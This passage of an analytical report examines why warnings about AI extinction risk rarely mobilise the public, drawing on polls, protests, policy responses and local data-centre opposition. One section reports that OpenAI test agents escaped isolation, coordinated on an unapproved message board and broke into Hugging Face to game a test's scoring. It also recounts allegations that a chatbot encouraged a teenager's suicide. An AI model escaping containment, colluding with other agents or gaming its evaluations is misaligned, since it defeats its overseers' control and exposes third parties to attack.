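The audience did not represent the general public. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. People who find the subject absurd probably did not attend. About half of the roughly 180 people there could not be matched, and some of the rest may have felt they should show that the talk had worked. Soares gave the talk and helped write the study, and his institute campaigns against building superhuman AI.

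Kestin and Soares did not ask anyone to act, so their study shows only that an hour of argument can change what some interested listeners believe. The fifteen newcomers are the most informative group because none of them became less worried, but fifteen people at one event are too few to generalise from.

### Avoiding thoughts of death

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes three psychological barriers to explain why extinction warnings fail. The best-known, drawn from terror management theory, is that people avoid thinking about their own death. The theory holds that reminders of death cause deep anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world. The paper suggests that many people may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a message about everyone dying.

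In the theory's standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something less disturbing, such as watching television. They then read essays for and against their country. In an American study from 1994, those who had written about death favoured the patriotic essay more strongly. Many Labs 4, a replication project, repeated that study at 21 laboratories with about 2,200 people and found no such effect, even at laboratories that had followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied that the effect reappeared when laboratories with few participants were left out, as the project had originally planned. A finding that depends on which laboratories are counted is weak evidence for a claim about most of the public.

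Even if the effect is real, it does not clearly predict apathy. A 1989 study cited in the paper reported that thoughts of death made people harsher towards those who broke moral rules, so people thinking about death might well want to punish a reckless AI company.

The American survey fits the theory poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. The children theme came second, and in focus groups on it people repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. People were willing to think about death when they could picture who might die and how. The newcomers at Harvard did not play down the danger either, and people who watched *The Day After* said they were more willing to join anti-nuclear activity afterwards.

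### Misjudging exponential growth

People also tend to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. If you put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after it, the last square holds more than nine quintillion grains. The paper argues that people who cannot sense this will dismiss scenarios in which AI systems build better AI systems, each faster than the last, because such scenarios feel unrealistic.

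Psychologists have found this bias many times, even among well-educated people who know about it. If nearly everybody shares the bias, it cannot explain why a few hundred people join a protest while their neighbours stay at home.

The tendency to underestimate compound growth could still explain why extinction moves people less than job losses, since people can imagine today's AI replacing a translator without any further progress. But this bias affects estimates of how soon a danger will arrive, and a person may expect AI to become dangerous without working out a growth curve. Similarly, Americans gave up spray cans in 1975 without working out the chemistry of ozone loss. None of the four studies measured the bias. A simple test would be to teach some people about compound growth before they read an extinction warning, then compare their willingness to act with that of people who read only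 the warning.

### Lacking a personal connection

The remaining barrier is that people have no experience of an AI takeover and cannot relate it to their own lives. The paper draws on the self-reference effect, in which people remember a word better if they have been asked whether it describes them. Remembering a word is very different from joining a campaign, and the paper acknowledges that it infers how these theories apply to AI, without direct experimental evidence.

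This barrier nevertheless has the most support. In the British trial, people were more willing to act on harms they saw as happening now. Outside AI, *Behavioral Interventions Motivate Action to Address Climate Change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) compared many ways of getting people to act on climate change. Approaches that drew on more than one psychological mechanism worked best, such as asking people to imagine a future involving themselves or those close to them. That is more encouraging than the review by van Valkengoed and colleagues, which found little benefit in making climate change feel nearer. Picturing one's own family in the future may motivate people more than watching a video of local damage.

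People also respond to harms that would affect others. Messages about children came second even among people who were not parents. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the researchers identified a group they called World Guardians, who often vote and sign petitions. They thought their own jobs were fairly safe, but they were almost twice as likely as others to worry about how AI would affect future generations. The researchers chose the group partly because its members take part in politics, so their activity is to be expected. Their concerns still suggest that people can act for others when they can imagine who those others are.

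Extinction threatens everyone's children, so in principle campaigners could appeal to concern for children here too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on a test of stories written in 2023, suggests that vivid accounts of AI risk work better, particularly when they centre on people. In the American survey, however, storytelling messages did worse than plain statements of risk. The survey paper suggests that films such as *The Terminator*, with their vivid pictures of machines out of control, may make the danger look like fiction. A story about one named family might avoid that problem, but it would have to describe events that have not happened, whereas campaigners on children's chatbots can point to real ones.

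## Loss-of-control incidents and warnings in 2026

Campaigners on children's chatbots could name teenagers who had died, but until 2026 people who warned about losing control of AI were mostly describing things that had not happened. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into another company's systems. In September, people from inside the leading AI companies said publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Kasperson and colleagues counted accidents and resignations on grounds of conscience among the events that the public may read as signs of worse to come. If such events can turn worry about loss of control into action, the effect should be visible in the second half of 2026.

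### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing their cybersecurity skills and meant to keep them isolated. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

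This was misalignment in a plain sense, because the agents pursued an aim that OpenAI had not intended. It fell far short of a lasting loss of control, since OpenAI went on developing and releasing models. The most worrying detail is that hundreds of agents that should have been separate worked together on something no person had asked for.

Details of the break-in emerged gradually, with METR's findings coming some weeks after the attack. In mid-September the Pakistani newspaper that carried Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also reported that the "rogue agents" had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack. The phrase caught on, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The Associated Press report *Most Americans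 think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) said that the risk of AI evading human control had once been "the stuff of science fiction" and was becoming a more pressing concern. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot".

Journalists, pollsters and the company responsible all treated the event as a sign of worse to come. It is less clear that the public did. Nobody was hurt or had to leave home, whereas some 140,000 people fled the area around Three Mile Island. Many people had probably never heard of Hugging Face, and there was nothing to photograph. The agents were trying to get a better mark in a test, which does not sound like a threat to humanity unless one already knows why researchers worry about such behaviour.

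### Warnings from inside the companies

The September warnings were easier to understand. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, recounts both statements in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) and describes a surge of public attention. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken".

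Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, which is compatible with his estimate because the estimate covers systems that companies may build over the next ten years. But a number and a deadline are easier to repeat than that qualification, much as "twelve years" was easier to repeat than the IPCC's emissions scenarios.

Coxon's resignation gave people someone to blame. That mattered in the British message trial, where anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But Anadolu Agency reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development of advanced AI, as did Elon Musk. After Three Mile Island, most Americans thought the operator was concealing the danger. That accusation is harder to make against a company whose chief executive describes the danger in public, although people can still ask why he keeps building the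 technology.

### Concern before and after

Pollsters rushed to measure public concern after the warnings. A Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted online on 13–15 September and described by Anadolu Agency, found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, including 17% who called this almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Most of the pollsters' questions were new, so the results cannot show how much public opinion had changed.

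Tracking public concern requires asking the same question at different times. The longest such series on extinction comes from YouGov, which asked 20,810 Americans in spring 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in a smaller poll that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov reported in 2025 that concern had grown since March of that year, so it was already recovering about a year before the break-in.

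YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published around the time of the September warnings, reported that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. If about a quarter of Americans are liberals and concern among everyone else stayed the same, the national total would have risen by about five percentage points since 2023. That would leave it only a little above the 46% of spring 2023.

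Three other series measure feelings about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm or good in people's daily lives. Of the three, only Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) has a reading between the break-in and the September warnings.

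| Question | Before July 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (spring 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), then rising in 2025 | | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) | | |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Almost the same in March 2026 as in September | | 53% |
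| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% (late 2024) | 30% | |

The largest change in the table came between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, when the share of people more concerned than excited rose by 14 points. No change in 2026 was comparable. The Quinnipiac series is the most direct test of both triggers together, because one reading came before them and the other after, and the results hardly changed. However, Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and someone can become much more afraid of a catastrophe without expecting AI to make their daily life worse.

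Anger grew by 11 points in under two years. Half of the Americans in the August survey also said they were worried, as did 48% of those who use AI every day. The survey cannot show what people were angry about, and by then there were many possible causes besides the break-in, including jobs, chatbots and data centres.

### Why concern can look half as large

Polls taken in the same month can suggest very different levels of fear about losing control of AI, and so can questions within a single poll. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when asked whether they were more concerned about autonomous agents harming humanity or people using AI to do harm, 33% chose agents and 52% chose people.

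Both results can be accurate. Respondents can answer the survival question with every AI risk in mind, including deaths that people might cause with AI, but in the other question they have to choose between risks. Someone who fears both rogue agents and terrorists with chatbots, but fears the terrorists slightly more, counts as concerned in the survival question and is not in the 33% in the other.

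A forced-choice question can also make concern appear to fall over time. Suppose half of the public picks loss of control as its main worry about AI one year. The next year job losses become more alarming, and only a quarter picks loss of control, although nobody fears it less. Polls that asked for people's main worry would show concern halving, while polls that asked whether people were concerned about loss of control would show no change, or an increase. Competing worries did grow in this period. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025.

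The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. A person who thinks extinction extremely unlikely but dreadful may truthfully say they are very concerned about it, or not concerned at all. Politico avoided this problem by asking how large the risk was, but its middle answer, "moderate", is vague. Only 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain", yet Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the result as proof that most people believed the AI leaders' warnings. "Terrified" is a strong word for someone who sees a moderate risk.

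Poll answers about what to do also depend on the options offered. Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it, and 48% chose the pause against 31% who chose to continue. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, which 47% chose, while only 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys to see how much wording mattered. When surveys offer a middle answer, many people choose it (37% in Pew's survey) and few answer positively (9% in both Pew's and Gallup's). But in all five surveys, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. The general direction of opinion is therefore well established, but the exact level of fear about extinction is not.

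### The party gap

In 2023 liberals were slightly less worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 they were 17 points more worried, because their worry had grown while conservatives' had hardly changed. The American parties divided differently over climate change, where Republicans also moved away from the scientists.

The gap between parties varies with the question. Before the break-in, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI. On 18–21 September, it asked how serious the risks of AI were (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September.

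| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov, before July) | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (Politico, by 2024 vote) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Want development to pause (Politico, by 2024 vote) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

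Republicans and Democrats are closest on whether AI could destroy humanity. They differ more about the speed of development, a question more closely tied to President Donald Trump's policy. Similar shares of both parties also told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but they disagreed much more about competing with China and protecting the environment.

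Trump is the most likely cause of the party gap. The Associated Press reported that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, while Politico's pollsters were still collecting answers. His remark gave Republicans who trust him a reason to discount the warnings and Democrats a reason to believe them. But the earlier YouGov poll had already found a nine-point gap, so the remark cannot explain all of it. Rutgers found that in late 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. It also found that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. People may judge a technology partly by who is in charge of it.

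The gap could help or hinder mobilisation. A movement gains money and members when a large party takes it up, as German campaigners against nuclear power found after Chernobyl, but it may also lose the other party's supporters. Neither has happened yet, because voters don't associate the issue with a party. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

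### How high the issue ranked

Before the break-in, few voters treated AI as a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

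By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. The other 4% who ranked it that high must have had other reasons, such as jobs. It is unfair to say the 25% who expected extinction but left AI out of their top two "don't care", since they had only two choices and may have been worrying about rent or a sick parent. Still, a person who really expected AI to kill their family would surely have included it. Many probably gave "likely" as a quick answer to a strange question.

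People also seldom think of AI as an extinction risk unless someone mentions it. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,450 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Some 58% wrote climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons, and 37% pandemics. Asteroids and other cosmic events came up in 25% of answers, and AI in 9%. In an earlier YouGov poll that gave people a list, about 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the idea plausible only once they see it, or may feel silly raising it.

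The Argument's pollsters expected this to change fast if the danger became real. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared it to abortion. Until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that guaranteed abortion rights, polls had understated how much voters would punish Republicans for its end. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make the issue matter more to voters.

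The break-in and the warnings were a small version of that crisis. The public may well be paying more attention to AI risk than in June, but the economy and the government were still the most common answers to Gallup's open question in September. The comparison with abortion suggests that a break-in would have less effect, because the end of *Roe* immediately changed what women in Texas could do, whereas the Hugging Face break-in didn't change the lives of people outside the companies.

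Many Americans already feared AI for other reasons. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes Chapman University's latest survey, conducted in the spring. AI harming the political process was the third most common fear and AI hurting the economy the seventh, the first time any fear of AI had reached the top ten. AI's effects on the environment, jobs and relationships were in the top 25. None of these five fears is about AI escaping human control. People seem to see AI as one of the things powerful people do to them, along with official corruption, which was again the most common fear.

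Americans also see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% thought that generative AI, which produces text and images, was very or extremely risky for society, 32% thought so for the average American, and 23% for themselves. Gallup's climate polls show the same pattern.

### The protests

Protests about advanced AI were small both before and after the break-in. Campaigners marched in London in February. In September, the month of the resignations, they protested in San Francisco and outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's office. They held a walkout on 20 October and marches on 14 and 21 November, with another march planned for 5 December. The protests have drawn between a few dozen and about a thousand people.

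Many public events about AI risk are small. On 5 October, the day the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety, a "small group" held up signs outside City Hall, according to the caption of an Associated Press photograph that ran with the story by Ortutay and Sanders. In that story's poll, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The same week, Marketplace ran a feature on a San Francisco picnic where people met to discuss AI risk.

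The 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned represent roughly 100 million adults. A march of a thousand people amounts to one marcher for every 100,000 of them. The 1982 Central Park rally was about a thousand times larger in proportion to the nuclear freeze's supporters. This comparison overstates the relative size of the AI marches because it assumes that all the marchers were American.

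The Clamshell Alliance could call a rally within days of Three Mile Island because it already had supporters from its campaign at Seabrook. The AI campaign had no following as large and no building site to occupy.

The walkout copied a tactic that had worked for Greta Thunberg, letting people take part wherever they worked or studied. Her strike took about seven months to grow into a movement of more than a million people, so six weeks is too soon to call this one a failure. But pupils in 2019 knew there would be another strike every Friday, and they could bring their school friends.

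Many worried people also doubt that they can do anything. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who can imagine driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night. He brought up *The Terminator* without prompting and said that people could relate to it, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know." In Fiske's review, Freeze activists stood out for not feeling powerless.

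### The November midterms

Americans voted on 3 November for a new House of Representatives and a third of the Senate, about two months after the warnings. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The headline does not follow from this finding, because an opinion affects a vote only if the voter cares about it more than about other things and the candidates disagree on it.

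Neither condition held for most voters. The Argument found that AI ranked low in June. By late September only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on AI, and around three in ten in each party trusted neither, which left them no obvious way to vote on the issue. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation but did not expect Democrats to do better. "You're all just sitting there," she said of politicians in Washington.

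Loss of control probably decided very few races, whereas data centres figured in several major ones because a candidate can promise to block a data centre. Public opinion may have influenced politicians less directly. Just over a month before the vote, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, which a president has reason to notice however voters rank the issue.

### Whether someone manufactured the alarm

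Sceptics say the industry, not the public, created the panic. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings of human extinction were marketing, intended to make their products look more powerful or important, while about half thought they were sincere. Trump's word "hoax" is a cruder version of the charge. Kayser-Bril argues more carefully that in 2023 talk of enormous future dangers helped companies avoid rules on present harms.

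The polling history gives the sceptics some support, because public worry seems to follow publicity more closely than it follows what AI systems can do. Concern in the YouGov series was high in spring 2023, just after the open letter that Musk and other executives signed. It fell by ten points by the end of 2024, although AI systems improved greatly during those two years. It was high again, at least among liberals, when executives repeated their warnings in 2026. Pollsters add to the publicity, since they asked about extinction because it was in the news, and the press then reported their results.

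But publicity can be accurate. Most people learned about the ozone layer from scientists and television, and could not have noticed it on their own. It matters more whether the people behind this publicity gained from it. Executives might, if fear makes their products look powerful or if new rules burden smaller rivals. Coxon and Robinson, however, gave up jobs at two of the most valuable companies in the world. People can resign for mixed reasons, and a critic may win fame, but someone who says that Anthropic is behaving irresponsibly is unlikely to be trying to sell its models.

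The break-in is the hardest incident to explain as advertising. It happened, METR investigated it, and it brought OpenAI a lawsuit. A company could find cheaper ways to advertise its agents' abilities. The sceptics have a stronger case about the size of the risk than about the origin of the warnings. A mishap in a test is, by itself, weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone within ten years, and people who already believed that it would were quick to connect the two.

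A deliberately manufactured alarm would also need to move people to act, and this one led few of them to do more than answer a pollster. OpenAI's critics and its executives both said throughout September that the danger was extreme, but the largest crowds that resulted were small enough to fit in a school hall.

### What governments and companies did

Governments did much more than the size of the crowds would suggest, although little of it is binding yet. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Another Democrat,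 Senator Chris Van Hollen, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and thorough testing, according to Common Dreams. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit is the clearest case of a policy response to the break-in itself. It came four months later and required a government lawyer and existing law, not public mobilisation.

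Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Both had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research.

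Heads of government mostly issued statements. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but Voice of America noted that this was not in any written statement from the talks. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue it through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and has indicated that a British law should wait until after that.

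Companies acted too. In mid-September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create an AI standards body. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model because it fell short in internal alignment tests. Public alarm may have made the decision easier to defend, but OpenAI had other reasons to be careful after July, including the risk of lawsuits.

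Most of these steps had causes that did not depend on a change in public opinion. The Commission already had a 2024 law and the companies' own disclosures. American and Chinese officials have their own reasons to fear each other's systems. British MPs had asked for an AI bill in September. Officials can act on expert advice even when the public is not mobilised, as they did with the 1988 American law on radon. Public concern probably helped by making action safe for politicians. A senator risks little by proposing independent safety standards for AI companies when 86% of Americans support them, even if they slow development, and 9% oppose them.

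Trump's changes of tone are the best evidence that public opinion had an effect. He called the danger a hoax on 14 September. On 4 October, after two weeks of polls showing that majorities were worried, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But other events in those weeks, including talks with Beijing, may also have influenced him, and the change did not last. On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterms, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

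## Data centres and children's chatbots: AI issues that did mobilise people

On 3 November 2026, the day of the American midterm elections, people in at least 38 towns, cities and other jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centres, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026). That autumn's marches about losing control of AI were tiny by comparison. Parents had also changed laws and products by suing over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Americans do mobilise over some AI issues, and people who organise over one might go on to others.

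### The opposition to data centres in numbers

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software. Companies have built them for decades, but AI needs far more computing than earlier software did. By February 2026 the United States had more than 3,000 data centres in operation and at least 1,500 in development.

Most counts of the opposition to data centres come from Data Center Watch, a tracker owned by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its analysts counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, Fortune (2026) reported. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives their count for the second quarter of 2026 as 843, with groups in every state except Hawaii. Growth may have slowed because most places with a proposed data centre already had an opposition group.

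The table shows how many data centre projects local opposition blocked or delayed. The 2025 total comes from Fortune, the figures for the first quarter of 2026 from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and those for the second quarter from TechSpot. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports third-quarter figures from Relae, a different tracker.

| Period | Projects | Planned investment | What the tracker counted |
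|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The last row leaves out delays, so it does not show a decline. Relae counted only seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025. Of the 16 in the 2026 quarter, local governments formally rejected seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five.

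These totals overstate the damage to the industry, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a developer who loses one site can look for another. The largest American technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. Still, 45 projects is more than half of the large ones Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter, so local opposition has become a normal obstacle for developers.

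Public opinion turned against local data centres in about a year. In Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 51% of voters supported building data centres in their area in March 2025 and 26% opposed it. By April 2026, about a quarter supported it and 65% opposed it. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a March 2026 poll, 71% opposed a local data centre, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant. Opposition to data centres was about the same as opposition to a local nuclear plant had been soon after Chernobyl.

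Polls that offer a neutral answer find less opposition. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 61% of respondents opposed a data centre in their area in June and July 2026, up from 49% in February and March, and 25% neither supported nor opposed one.

Fortune describes a report by a global advisory firm in which only 8% of data centre opponents lived near one. Most of the rest were objecting to a data centre that might be built, as the farmers at Wyhl did when they occupied the site of a planned reactor.

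### How Monterey Park banned data centres

In 2025 HMC StratCap, the American arm of an Australian asset manager, applied to build a data centre in a vacant business complex in Monterey Park, a city of about 62,000 people just east of Los Angeles. The data centre would be 247,480 square feet, according to City of Monterey Park's *1977 Saturn Data Center City Council Public Hearing Notice November 19 2025* (2025). Steven Kung, who lives some 1,300 feet from the site, told LAist that he learned of the plan only when his husband showed him a social media post by SGV Progressive Action, a local campaign group. "I was incensed that no one had told me," he said.

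Kung joined No Data Center Monterey Park, a group of residents and activists who wanted the council to keep data centres out of the city. They ran teach-ins, knocked on doors and handed out yard signs. Resilience lists their worries, including round-the-clock power use, diesel generator fumes, groundwater pollution and the 12 million gallons of water a year needed for cooling. About 110 American households use that much, so the volume of water probably mattered less than residents not having agreed to give it up.

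In January 2026 residents packed Monterey Park's council chamber, and the council imposed a 45-day moratorium, according to LAist's *Monterey Park council approves moratorium on controversial data center*. On 4 February councillors voted unanimously to draft a ballot measure banning data centres. Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026) reports that many union representatives spoke in favour of the project that night and a lawyer for the developer threatened to sue. HMC withdrew its application in April, according to Bisnow's *SoCal City Decisively Passes First-In-Nation Data Center Ban*.

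The vote went ahead anyway. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* gives the official result as 10,321 votes to 1,362. Governing notes that only another ballot measure can overturn the ban.

The campaigners won everything they asked for in about six months because the city controlled the use of its own land. They have less power over neighbouring cities. LAist's *San Gabriel Valley residents fighting data centers hit a 12-mile-long snag* (2026) describes how the campaign, by then a regional coalition, ran into difficulty with the City of Industry, a business centre that is not accountable to the residents around it.

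### When the town says no and loses

Saline Township in Michigan was less fortunate. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data centre. The developer, Related Digital, sued two days later, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The township had no industrial land, so the company could argue that the zoning unlawfully excluded a whole category of business.

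The township's lawyers thought the case would be hard to win, and the board voted 4–1 to settle. The terms include several million dollars a year for the community and a promise to restore the land if the data centre goes unused, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. In January 2026 the board made another zoning decision that blocked residents from forcing a referendum, ClickOnDetroit (2026) reports.

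The Saline data centre is for OpenAI and Oracle and will cover about 2.2 million square feet, nine times the size of the one in Monterey Park. Two cases prove little, but a company that has committed billions of dollars to a site has more reason to go to court over it. If such companies often do so, local campaigns will stop small data centres more often than the huge ones that the leading AI companies need.

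### Why a planning vote makes action easy

People can object to data centres for ordinary reasons, without any theory of machine intelligence. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or the loss of land, a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share who thought data centres mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% in January to 50% in August, and the share who thought them mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49%.

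The planning system then gives people a way to act on their objections. A handful of councillors must vote at a hearing with a set date and place, and a resident can take part by giving up an evening. A councillor who ignores a full chamber may lose the next election. Residents also win if nothing happens, because a project without a permit does not get built.

Residents lose little by refusing a data centre. HMC said its project would generate more than $5 million a year, but even if all of that had gone to the city, it would have been only about $80 per resident. People in a city that bans data centres can still use ChatGPT. The losses fall mostly on the developer and on the workers who would have built the data centre, which explains why unions took the developer's side in Monterey Park.

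The issue moved easily from local councils into elections and state politics. Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. By late summer New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in favour of data centres.

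In Texas, Democrats campaigned on data centres and won the governorship and a Senate seat. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that James Talarico, the new senator, had promised to end a tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented giving billions to data centres while officials said there was no money for schools. It is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed, because Democrats also did well that night for other reasons.

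### From two deaths to state laws

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Character.AI's lawyers argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept this argument at that early stage. She let most of the claims proceed, including one that the app was a defective product.

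Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents then found that he had confided in ChatGPT for months, and sued OpenAI in August. Their complaint alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from talking to his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI denies responsibility. Its lawyers say that Adam had shown signs of risk for years and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. No trial has yet decided what part ChatGPT played in his death.

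Officials acted without waiting for one.

- **August 2025:** The attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions warned AI companies that they would hold them to account for harming children.
- **September 2025:** The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Raine said ChatGPT had become "a confidant and then a suicide coach". OpenAI introduced parental controls two weeks later.
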